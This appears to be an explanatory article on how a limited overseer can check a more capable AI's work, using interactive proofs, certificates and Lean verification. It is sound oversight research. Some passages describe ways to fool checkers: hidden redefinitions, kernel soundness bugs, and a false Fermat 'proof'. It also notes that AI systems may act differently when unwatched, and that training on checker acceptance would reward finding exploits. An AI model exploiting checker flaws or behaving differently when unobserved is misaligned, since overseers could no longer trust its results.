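# How a limited overseer can check the claims of a more capable AI system

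## What is a limited overseer asked to decide?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on checking work too large or difficult for the checker to redo. The checker may be a person, a small program or a weaker AI model. Much of the theory comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory and communication a problem takes to solve. Since the mid-1980s, researchers in that field have asked how a weak computer can test the claims of a far stronger one that it has no reason to trust.

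Suppose an AI system writes a 10,000-line program and claims that it does what the customer asked. The overseer has an hour to decide whether to approve it, which leaves about a third of a second to read each line. Running the program on a few examples is quicker but can miss faults in untested cases. A second AI system could review the code, but then the overseer has to decide whether to trust that system.

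Long documents raise the same difficulty. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a legal contract written by a language model, where every passage has to be right and only a person can judge whether it is. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. The obvious way for an expert to check these short answers is to read all the pages.

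A much larger case arose in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he considers the proof far too long for any human to check. It has 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step. Reading one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof a day after its release. Mathematics is unusually easy to oversee in this way because a simple program can check each step of a formal proof, while most programs and contracts don't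 come with steps that can be checked like this.

### Claims, provers and verifiers

The theory has two parties. The prover is the more capable, untrusted system that makes a claim and supports it. The verifier is the party with limited resources that accepts or rejects the claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definitions, with a weak but trusted AI system checking code from a stronger one as their running example. Let *X* be the set of all inputs, in their example all pairs of a specification and a piece of code, and let *S* be the subset for which the claim is true, so that the code does satisfy the specification. A valid proof system then has two properties:

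- Completeness: if the input is in *S*, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the input is not in *S*, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two error probabilities, ε_c and ε_s, must add up to less than 1. Otherwise, a verifier could satisfy the definition by ignoring the prover and tossing a coin, which makes both errors equal to one half.

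A prover can support the claim that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, by sending the number 83. The verifier confirms that 83 lies strictly between 1 and 8,051, divides 8,051 by 83, gets 97 with no remainder, and accepts. This check is complete because every composite number has such a factor, and an honest prover that knows one can send it. It is sound because a prime number has none. If the claim were about 8,053, which is prime, any number in the permitted range would leave a remainder and the verifier would reject. Both error probabilities are zero. Even for a number of several hundred digits, the division takes well under a second, while finding a factor can take an enormous amount of computation. The factor is a simple certificate, a piece of data that lets a verifier check a claim with little computation.

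Completeness applies only to a prover that is honest and able to do the work. Soundness applies to every prover, including one built to deceive, so the verifier doesn't need to judge the prover's character. For the same reason, the overseer learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. If the prover had sent 7 as a factor to support the claim that 8,051 is composite, the verifier would have found a remainder of 1 and rejected the claim, even though it is true. The prover may have been lying, or it may have been unable to find a factor.

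Protocols for larger computations mostly rely on random checks, so they leave some risk of error. In the main protocol of Guan and colleagues, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, and an honest prover always succeeds. A verifier can therefore run the protocol ten times with fresh randomness and accept only if every run passes, which reduces a cheating prover's chance of success to at most 1 in 59,049. For their experiment, they chose an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion.

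### What may be scarce

"Limited" can mean several things, and the overseer should know which of them applies before choosing a method. At least five resources may run short:

- Computing time. A verifying program has to finish in far fewer steps than the original computation took, or the overseer might as well repeat the computation.
- Human judgements. Each clause that a lawyer reads costs minutes and a fee.
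- Bits of transcript read. The full record of the prover's work may be too long to read, or even to send.
- Rounds of exchange. Every question has to wait for its answer, which matters a good deal if the one asking is a person.
- Trusted randomness. The verifier needs random choices that the prover cannot predict or influence.

The last item is easy to underrate. Suppose that 100 of the program's 10,000 lines are faulty, and that the overseer can recognise a faulty line on reading it. If the overseer reads 300 lines chosen at random, it has about a 5% chance of missing all the faults. If the prover knows beforehand which lines the overseer will read, it can put the faults elsewhere, and the overseer is certain to miss them all.

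A protocol can use little of one resource and much of another. Guan and colleagues tested theirs on circuits, which are computations laid out as networks of simple operations called gates. The circuits contained between 256 and about 67 million calls to a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. The verifier made a median of about 76 calls across this range. It took less time than evaluating the whole circuit directly only when the circuit contained at least about seven million calls, and it took an eighth of the time at the largest size. Those timings leave out a preprocessing step in which the verifier reads each circuit's full description once. The experiment is preliminary and uses a single toy classifier, but it seems to show that the protocol's usefulness to an overseer depends on what each call involves. The protocol would save effort even on small circuits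 if each call were a question to a lawyer, but if each call took a fraction of a second on a laptop, redoing the work would be faster for circuits with fewer than seven million calls.

An overseer can also accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for fewer rounds of interaction. One protocol from Chen and colleagues is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, but its number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Another of their protocols handles the same kind of computation in a constant number of rounds, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

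### What a prover can establish

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Four of these classes also describe how much a verifier can learn with different kinds of help. In each, the verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

P contains the yes-or-no problems that the verifier can decide alone. Compositeness is one of them, because fast tests can determine whether a number is composite without finding a factor. NP contains the problems for which a prover can establish a "yes" with one short message that the verifier can check quickly.

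The restriction to "yes" answers matters in practice. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun in March 2003 found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances, so the route was a certificate that a tour of that length exists, but it didn't show that no shorter tour exists. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and computation equal to about 85 years on a single machine, to show that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. Similarly, an overseer who asks an AI system for a workable plan may get something easy to check, but asking for the best plan poses a much harder question, even if the system returns the same plan.

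Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, which would mean that finding a certificate can be fundamentally harder than checking one. If the two classes were equal, a verifier could find its own certificates in polynomial time and in principle would not need a prover for these problems, though the method might be too slow to use. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. According to Eurasia Review, the claims, if correct, would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow such algorithms must be, but would leave P versus NP open. Independent researchers were still examining the claims in late November.

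PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A full winning strategy could be astronomically long because it must cover every possible reply, but a single prover can still convince a verifier that the first player can force a win by answering random challenges over many rounds. NEXP is believed to be larger still. A certificate for a "yes" answer to a NEXP problem may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. Two provers that cannot communicate with each other can still convince the verifier, because it can compare their answers about the same certificate.

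Hammond and Adam-Day match protocols for neural networks to these classes in the same way. A single message from one prover corresponds to NP, many rounds with one prover to PSPACE, and two provers to NEXP. Debate, in which two systems with opposed interests argue before the verifier, also corresponds to PSPACE. These results describe the limits of the verifier. They do not show that any real machine could act as the prover, which may take far more computation than anyone has.

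They also assume that someone can write the whole problem down as a computation, which nobody can do for the question of whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists therefore add an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect. An oracle may stand for a lawyer's judgement or a large database such as the web. The claim that a contract is acceptable then becomes a claim about a computation that puts each clause to the lawyer and combines the replies. The verifier wants to be sure of the result after asking the lawyer only a few questions.

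Modelling judgement as an oracle means that the classical methods for PSPACE and NEXP do not carry over directly, because they rewrite the whole computation as algebra and nobody can look inside the oracle's step. The oracle's answers also define what counts as correct, so if the lawyer always overlooks a certain kind of trap, even a protocol with perfect soundness will reproduce the mistake.

### Correct answers, faithful computation and trust

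An overseer reviewing the 10,000-line program may want to know whether the program is correct, whether the system really ran the tests whose results it reports, and whether the system is trustworthy enough in general that its next program needs less scrutiny. People easily confuse these questions, and evidence that helps answer one can be worthless for another.

Correctness is relative to a specification, the precise statement of what the answer should satisfy. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, that Anthropic published in November 2026 with a version in Lean. According to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Lean confirms only the statements encoded in the formal files, which might not capture everything the paper claims. For the Riemann Hypothesis,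 the Lean and Mathlib communities treated checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim as a separate job. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the specification for the customer's program is partly in plain English and partly taken for granted, so no such comparison is possible in their example.

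A system that claims faithful computation is claiming that a specific program, run on a specific input, gave a specific output. Even if the claim is true, the answer can be wrong because the system ran the wrong program. A system can also give a correct answer without having done the computation it reports. For example, a verifier can confirm that 8,051 is composite by checking that 83 divides it, but this doesn't show how the prover found the factor.

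Certificates, interactive proofs, debate and recomputation directly address correctness or faithful computation. They do not measure general trustworthiness, because soundness is defined to hold for any prover, and a deceitful prover with a true claim passes as easily as an honest one. A long record of accepted answers is some reason to expect the next answer of the same kind to be good. But this is ordinary induction with no stated probability, and the system may behave differently where it expects no check.

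Developers can use the same check in deployment and in training. In deployment, the verdict determines whether anyone acts on an answer. In training, the verdict becomes a label or a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the overseer accepts its answers more often. Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both worry about cost with training in mind, since an expert who reads the whole contract produces only one label.

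Training also makes soundness more important. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a verifier with a low average error from one that a prover has little chance of fooling on any input. A low average may be good enough for a system that makes honest mistakes. But training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so if one kind of faulty program reliably gets past it, the model can learn to write that kind, even if it rarely did so at first.

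## When can a certificate replace redoing the work?

A verifier given the factor 83 can confirm that 8,051 is composite without knowing how the prover found the factor. Many ordinary programs can supply similar evidence with every answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) calls such a program a certifying algorithm and the evidence a certificate, or witness. The user can check the certificate to confirm that no bug has corrupted that particular output. The program may still have bugs that would corrupt other outputs, but the user doesn't need to find them.

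### Answers that come with a witness

Write *x* for the input, *y* for the program's answer and *w* for the witness. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides with the same title, sets three conditions for the test that a checker applies to them:

- If *y* is the correct answer for *x*, some witness passes the test. If it isn't, none does.
- An elementary proof shows that a passing witness implies a correct answer.
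- The test is trivial to run. The checker has a simple structure, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of what it reads.

The first condition amounts to completeness and soundness with no chance of error.

Suppose a manager asks a program whether a team can be divided between two shifts so that nobody works alongside a person they have quarrelled with. If the answer is yes, the witness is the rota, and the manager only has to check that it puts the two people in each quarrel on different shifts. If the answer is no, the witness can be a ring of, say, five people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The shifts would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. Mehlhorn gives the mathematical version of this problem, colouring a network with two colours, and notes that a simple change to the standard algorithm makes it output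 these witnesses.

Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition on a list. If the conditions are "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c", then setting a and c to true and b to false meets all three. This choice is called a satisfying assignment, and it is a witness. A program may search for days to find one for a list of a million conditions, but the checker can verify it by going through the list once.

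A witness can even show that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a workshop makes a profit of $300 on each table and $200 on each chair. It has time to make four pieces of furniture and timber for at most three tables. A program recommends three tables and one chair, for a profit of $1,100. Its witness is a pair of prices, $200 for the time to make one piece and $100 for the timber for one table. At these prices, a table uses $300 of resources and a chair uses $200, the same as their profits. All the workshop's time and timber is worth 4 × $200 + 3 × $100 = $1,100, so no plan can earn more.

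This is a small linear program, a problem of maximising a total subject to limits on weighted sums of the unknowns. The prices solve a companion problem called the dual. A theorem guarantees that whenever a linear program has a best solution, some list of prices proves that solution is best, but the manager can check the arithmetic without knowing the theorem. Mehlhorn makes the same point about matching problems, where the user only has to understand why the witness sets a limit, not why such a witness always exists. The shortest round trip through Sweden was much harder to certify because a single list of prices usually gives a bound a little below the length of the shortest tour, so researchers have to split the problem into many cases.

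Since users need to trust only the checker, a company can keep its main program secret and publish just the checker, as Mehlhorn points out. The checker is also small enough to verify. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* reports proofs of correctness for checkers from LEDA, a large library of algorithms.

An overseer who is short of time needs a certificate that is much quicker to check than the work was to do. Mehlhorn states that every deterministic program has a certifying counterpart, but this does not guarantee a quick check. One general construction puts the program's text, a proof that the program is correct and a record of its whole run into the witness, and following that record takes about as long as running the program.

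### Checking a matrix product without a certificate

Sometimes an overseer can check an answer without a separate certificate. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, which each have *n* rows and *n* columns. The schoolbook method needs *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries, or *n*³ in all. For *n* = 10,000, that is 10¹² multiplications.

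The verifier instead picks a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the final list with *C* multiplied by *r*. If *C* is the product, the two lists agree. Each of these three multiplications takes only *n*² steps, so one round takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a product *C* that has 51 instead of 50 as its last entry. With *r* = (0, 1), the verifier computes *A*(*Br*) = (22, 50) and *Cr* = (22, 51), so it rejects the claim. With *r* = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), so it misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of *r* expose the false entry.

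Each round misses an error with probability at most one half, however large the tables are. To see why, let *D* be the difference between the true product and *C*, and suppose that *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in column *j*. The verifier misses the error only if every row of *D*, multiplied by *r*, gives zero. For the row that contains *d*, the result is *d* times the *j*th entry of *r*, plus terms that don't involve that entry. For any choice of the other entries of *r*, at most one of the *j*th entry's two possible values, zero and one, makes the result zero.

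Twenty independent rounds therefore miss an error with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million. They take about 6 × 10⁹ steps, roughly 1/167 as many as multiplying. If the verifier instead draws the entries of *r* from the whole numbers from 0 to 2²⁰ − 1, the same argument gives the same bound after a single round, although the arithmetic uses larger numbers.

The prover must commit to *C* before it learns *r*. Otherwise, it could choose a false table whose errors cancel for that list. The comparison also assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding can produce small differences even when everyone is honest, so a verifier whose computer rounds results needs a tolerance, and errors within that tolerance get through.

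### When the answer is that nothing works

A satisfying assignment proves that a list of conditions has a solution. If no solution exists, the prover has to rule out all 2ⁿ assignments of the *n* variables, and nobody knows a method of proof that is always short. If one existed, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal (coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates). Most complexity theorists expect that the two classes are different.

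The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how much certificates can differ in size. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The problem asks whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for 1 to 7,825. A colouring of the first 7,824 numbers fits in less than a kilobyte, and a laptop can check it in a moment. The proof of impossibility took about two days to compute on 800 processor cores and filled about 200 terabytes.

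Such a proof is a long list of consequences. For example, "a or b" and "not a or b" together imply that b is true. If two other conditions imply that b is false, the list ends in a contradiction and the original conditions have no solution. The checker needs no insight because it applies a simple rule at each line, but it must check every line. Heule and his colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. It takes less storage than the full proof but requires more computation from the verifier.

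The length of a certificate depends on the language of the proof as well as on the problem. Eleven pigeons obviously don't fit into ten holes with one pigeon in each. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that if a proof of this may only combine pairs of conditions, as in the example with a and b, its length must grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. In a richer language with counting and induction, the proof takes only a few lines. So when an overseer rejects a claim because it lacks a short certificate, one may still exist in a richer language.

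### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Proof assistants such as Lean have languages that can express nearly all of mathematics. In Lean, a finished proof is a data object, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The proof can be found by hand, by brute force or with a language model, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

The overseer still has to trust three things, starting with the kernel. The Lean project (2026) describes its kernel as small and runs a site where anyone can submit their own. Checking a proof with several kernels can expose a bug that a single kernel would miss.

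The overseer also needs to check the axioms, which are the statements that a proof may use without justification. Lean has three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely. A prover that adds a fourth may have assumed what it was supposed to prove. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", so the overseer needs to check that none remains.

Finally, a theorem's meaning depends on its definitions. According to Lean's reference manual, the double blue tick beside a theorem means that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. It does not mean that the definitions match what the reader has in mind. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 30 − 50 = 0. Suppose a bank asks for proof that no withdrawal can take an account below zero. If the program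 stores balances as natural numbers, the theorem is trivially true. A customer with $30 can still withdraw $50, leaving a recorded balance of zero and costing the bank $20.

Rute (2025) proposed a tool for dealing with untrusted provers that compares a submitted proof with a reference statement. Lean's Comparator works this way. The overseer writes a challenge file containing the theorem without a proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The prover supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Lean's instructions assume that the overseer controls or trusts everything the challenge file imports. They also assume that the overseer hasn't already tried to compile the solution, because compiling a Lean file can run code that its writer put there.

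A statement can mislead a human reader without breaking any rule of logic. *Adversarial inputs*, part of a guide to checking Lean proofs, warns that a prover might redefine a basic concept deep in the files, where a referee is unlikely to look. Lean's kernel will accept this as long as the new definition is logically sound.

An overseer may have little left to read if a theorem's statement is short and familiar, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In August 2026, agents running Claude wrote a Lean proof of it with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run except the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* adds that the proof uses only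 the three standard axioms and that a comparator matched the statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library. An overseer has to understand the one-line statement and the definitions it uses, but not the other 29,510 theorems, because an odd statement among them can't make the final one false.

### Proofs of something else

The right statement is harder to write when there is no well-known one to copy. For a program that sorts a list of names, the specification "the output is in alphabetical order" is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same names as the input. For the customer's 10,000-line program, nobody can be sure that the list of requirements is complete.

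Formal mathematics has had several mismatches of this kind. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the result had many errors. A textbook needs much more checking than Fermat's Last Theorem because the reader wants all of its definitions and theorems, and each one has to be checked against the original.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how translating a proof into Lean can hide a mistake in the original. In one example, a user gave a chatbot a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When the user asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid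 proof. Lean accepted the new proof, which confirms the theorem but not the user's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI released the solution in September 2026 as a paper with accompanying Lean code. One estimate in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the nearest Lean version needs *m* + 5, which is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's proof is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

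This mismatch matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to learn from the paper or build on one of its intermediate results, but it does no harm to one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the final Lean statement is the right one. As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed that the statement is right or audited the code's axioms.

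Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, as a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts. It rules out a program that checks every translation perfectly, but a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its Lean version.

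### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use that bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. The proof contained no placeholder, but it was invalid because it relied on a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to the official account quoted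 by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

This bug worked even against Comparator. An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have it, but Lean (2026) acknowledges that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, and Kumar demonstrated this. Multiplying two checkers' failure rates may be reasonable for accidents, but it overstates their safety against a capable prover, which can look for an input that defeats both.

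A flaw can also lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tiny false proof that Lean marked with blue ticks. Lean's logical definition of one text operation gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the original string. Trail of Bits combined the two results into a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The proof needed an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean showed this axiom when asked to list what the theorem depended on. An overseer who permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

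These bugs give little reason to doubt honest proofs, since a mathematician is very unlikely to run into a contradiction in nested data types by accident. The danger is greater when the prover gains from having its proof accepted. AI systems helped find all three bugs, and training a model on whether the checker accepts its proofs would reward it for finding another.

### AI-written proofs and verified programs

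Language models have become much better at writing formal proofs. PutnamBench is a set of several hundred problems from an American undergraduate competition, already stated in formal languages such as Lean. In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 problems, or about 7%. ByteDance reported 88% for Seed-Prover 1.5 that December. The two systems used different amounts of computation, so not all of the gain comes from better models.

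Research mathematics followed in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's researchers announced in November that they could do in 30 hours the work on Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days in August. Around the same time, the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Axiom reported that in the process it had found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's work.

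In 2009, the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported spending about 20 person-years proving that roughly 8,700 lines of code met their specification. Simpler properties take far less effort to prove. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, automated solvers run a billion times a day as part of the security controls for Amazon's S3 storage. These solvers are predictable because they handle only statements in a simple logical language.

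In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models ready-made specifications and had them write both the code and a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust), and 82% in Dafny, where an automated solver fills in much of the proof.

The 2025 benchmark Verina also tested whether models could write the specification. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the original study, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but it found a proof for only 3.6% on a single attempt. These figures are over a year old, and the progress in mathematics suggests that the proof rate has risen a lot since. The specification rate is more worrying for an overseer because the kernel rejects a wrong proof but accepts a valid proof of a wrong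 specification.

A proof covers only the part of a program that its specification describes. In April 2026, a researcher ran automated tests against lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, and found two bugs. One was in the code that reads archive files, where the specification had a gap. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. A 156-byte file could trigger this second bug. Neither bug contradicted anything the library's developers had proved.

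### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has provided a large test of what happens when only some results come with certificates. In February 2026, it published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a Lean certificate for each result. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they fell into 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model.

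Fewer than half of the main results had formal proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the share as about 42%, or about 156 families if each has one main result. Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third, perhaps because it counted differently or at another date. A formal proof may also cover less than the manuscript's title suggests. The title of family 365 describes recovering two geometric quantities from measurements on one patch of a boundary, but according to the reference list of *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), the listed formalisation is of a result about electrical conductivity.

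The first errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to one outdated citation. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with spotting the error. A kernel easily catches a wrong sign that breaks an argument.

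Outside review has been slow and partial. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without formal proofs.

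Other mathematicians have started writing certificates too. The Calderón paper cites a Lean proof of family 265 by Ruiz Chen and contributors from AxiomMath, and two separate Lean proofs of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, one by Alex Kontorovich and one by a programmer who uses the name LUOLINGc325. Harald Schilly has reused parts of OpenAI's Lean code to prove another theorem. This work is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of the 372 families, and a repository's existence doesn't show that anyone has compared its statements with the manuscript.

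The roughly 4,000 attempts affect the two groups of results differently. If a theorem has a valid Lean proof, it doesn't matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. A manuscript without one was released because a person or a model thought it looked right. More attempts mean more chances for a convincing but false argument to get through, so the number of failures is important evidence. Willison (2026) had pointed out in August that OpenAI didn't give this number for its earlier batch of results.

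### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for overseeing AI assume that checking work is generally easier than doing it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argues that the intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This takes only one line of code, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

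Paul Christiano, who helped develop several methods of scalable oversight, replied that most people get the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it from everyday life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into committing it. He thinks these cases bear on whether people can delegate work to AI because they come up wherever people delegate.

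Wentworth's counterexample is correct, but an overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. It can require a short proof that each program stops, and reject any program without one. This makes checking easy again, but the overseer will also reject some programs that do stop, because they have no short proof. The prover also has a harder job, because it has to make its work checkable. The requirement is worthwhile whenever enough useful work can meet it.

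The harder part of the disagreement is about flaws the overseer doesn't know to look for. Wentworth's example, in another 2022 essay, is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows indoor air out through the hose, which draws warm outdoor air in through gaps elsewhere in the building. Buyers feel the cold air near the machine and leave good reviews. Christiano disputed how much this reduces cooling, but the example still shows that a satisfied customer can miss a product's fault.

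Mathematics gives some support to both views. Anthropic recounts that Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that reviewers found a critical gap two months into checking it. Checking took far less time than producing the proof, which supports Christiano. But it still took several specialists who knew exactly what the proof was supposed to establish, and an overseer who can't say what would count as a fault has neither advantage.

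### Can a proof cover the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a three-part way to extend certificates to what AI systems do outside the computer. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

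A modest application could be an insulin pump controlled by an AI system. The specification might be that the patient's blood sugar never falls below a certain level. The world model would describe how fast insulin acts and how large the sensor's error can be. A proof that the controller meets the specification would cover every situation the model allows, including ones no tester would have tried. But if the sensor comes loose and its error exceeds the assumed limit, the patient is in danger even though the proof is still valid.

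Andrew Dickson makes the general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. He argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model precisely enough and whose starting conditions nobody could measure well enough. Even computer hardware can behave differently from its model. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that values in neighbouring rows change, which someone proving something about the program's code would normally assume to be impossible.

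Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered such critics in 2025. She accepts that the guarantees hold only relative to a model but argues that they can still be valuable because they make the assumptions explicit. A model can also allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The pump's developers could assume only that blood sugar changes no faster than some generous limit, then prove that the controller is safe in every case within it. This makes the model more likely to be true, but a controller that passes may have to be so cautious that it treats the patient badly.

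The reply is convincing for machines with a narrow job and well-understood physics. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that writes emails and code, because nobody has a credible model of how millions of people will respond to what it writes. Even for the pump, the overseer has to test claims about sensors against real sensors, and keep testing them as the sensors age. Pure mathematics has no equivalent task, since a definition in Lean needs reading only once. The developers can add a monitor that switches the pump to a safe mode when the readings stop fitting the model, but the monitor only helps with failures that show up in the readings.

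## How can questioning a single prover verify a long computation?

Suppose a company pays a data centre to run a simulation with a trillion steps and gets back a single number. A full record of the run could prove that the number is correct, but reading it would take the company about as long as running the simulation. According to *The Sum-Check Protocol*, lecture notes from MIT, researchers don't believe that every long computation has a proof much shorter than the computation.

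A verifier can also use an interactive proof, in which it sends the prover random challenges and checks whether the answers are consistent with each other. The exchange can be far shorter than the computation.

### Why questions help

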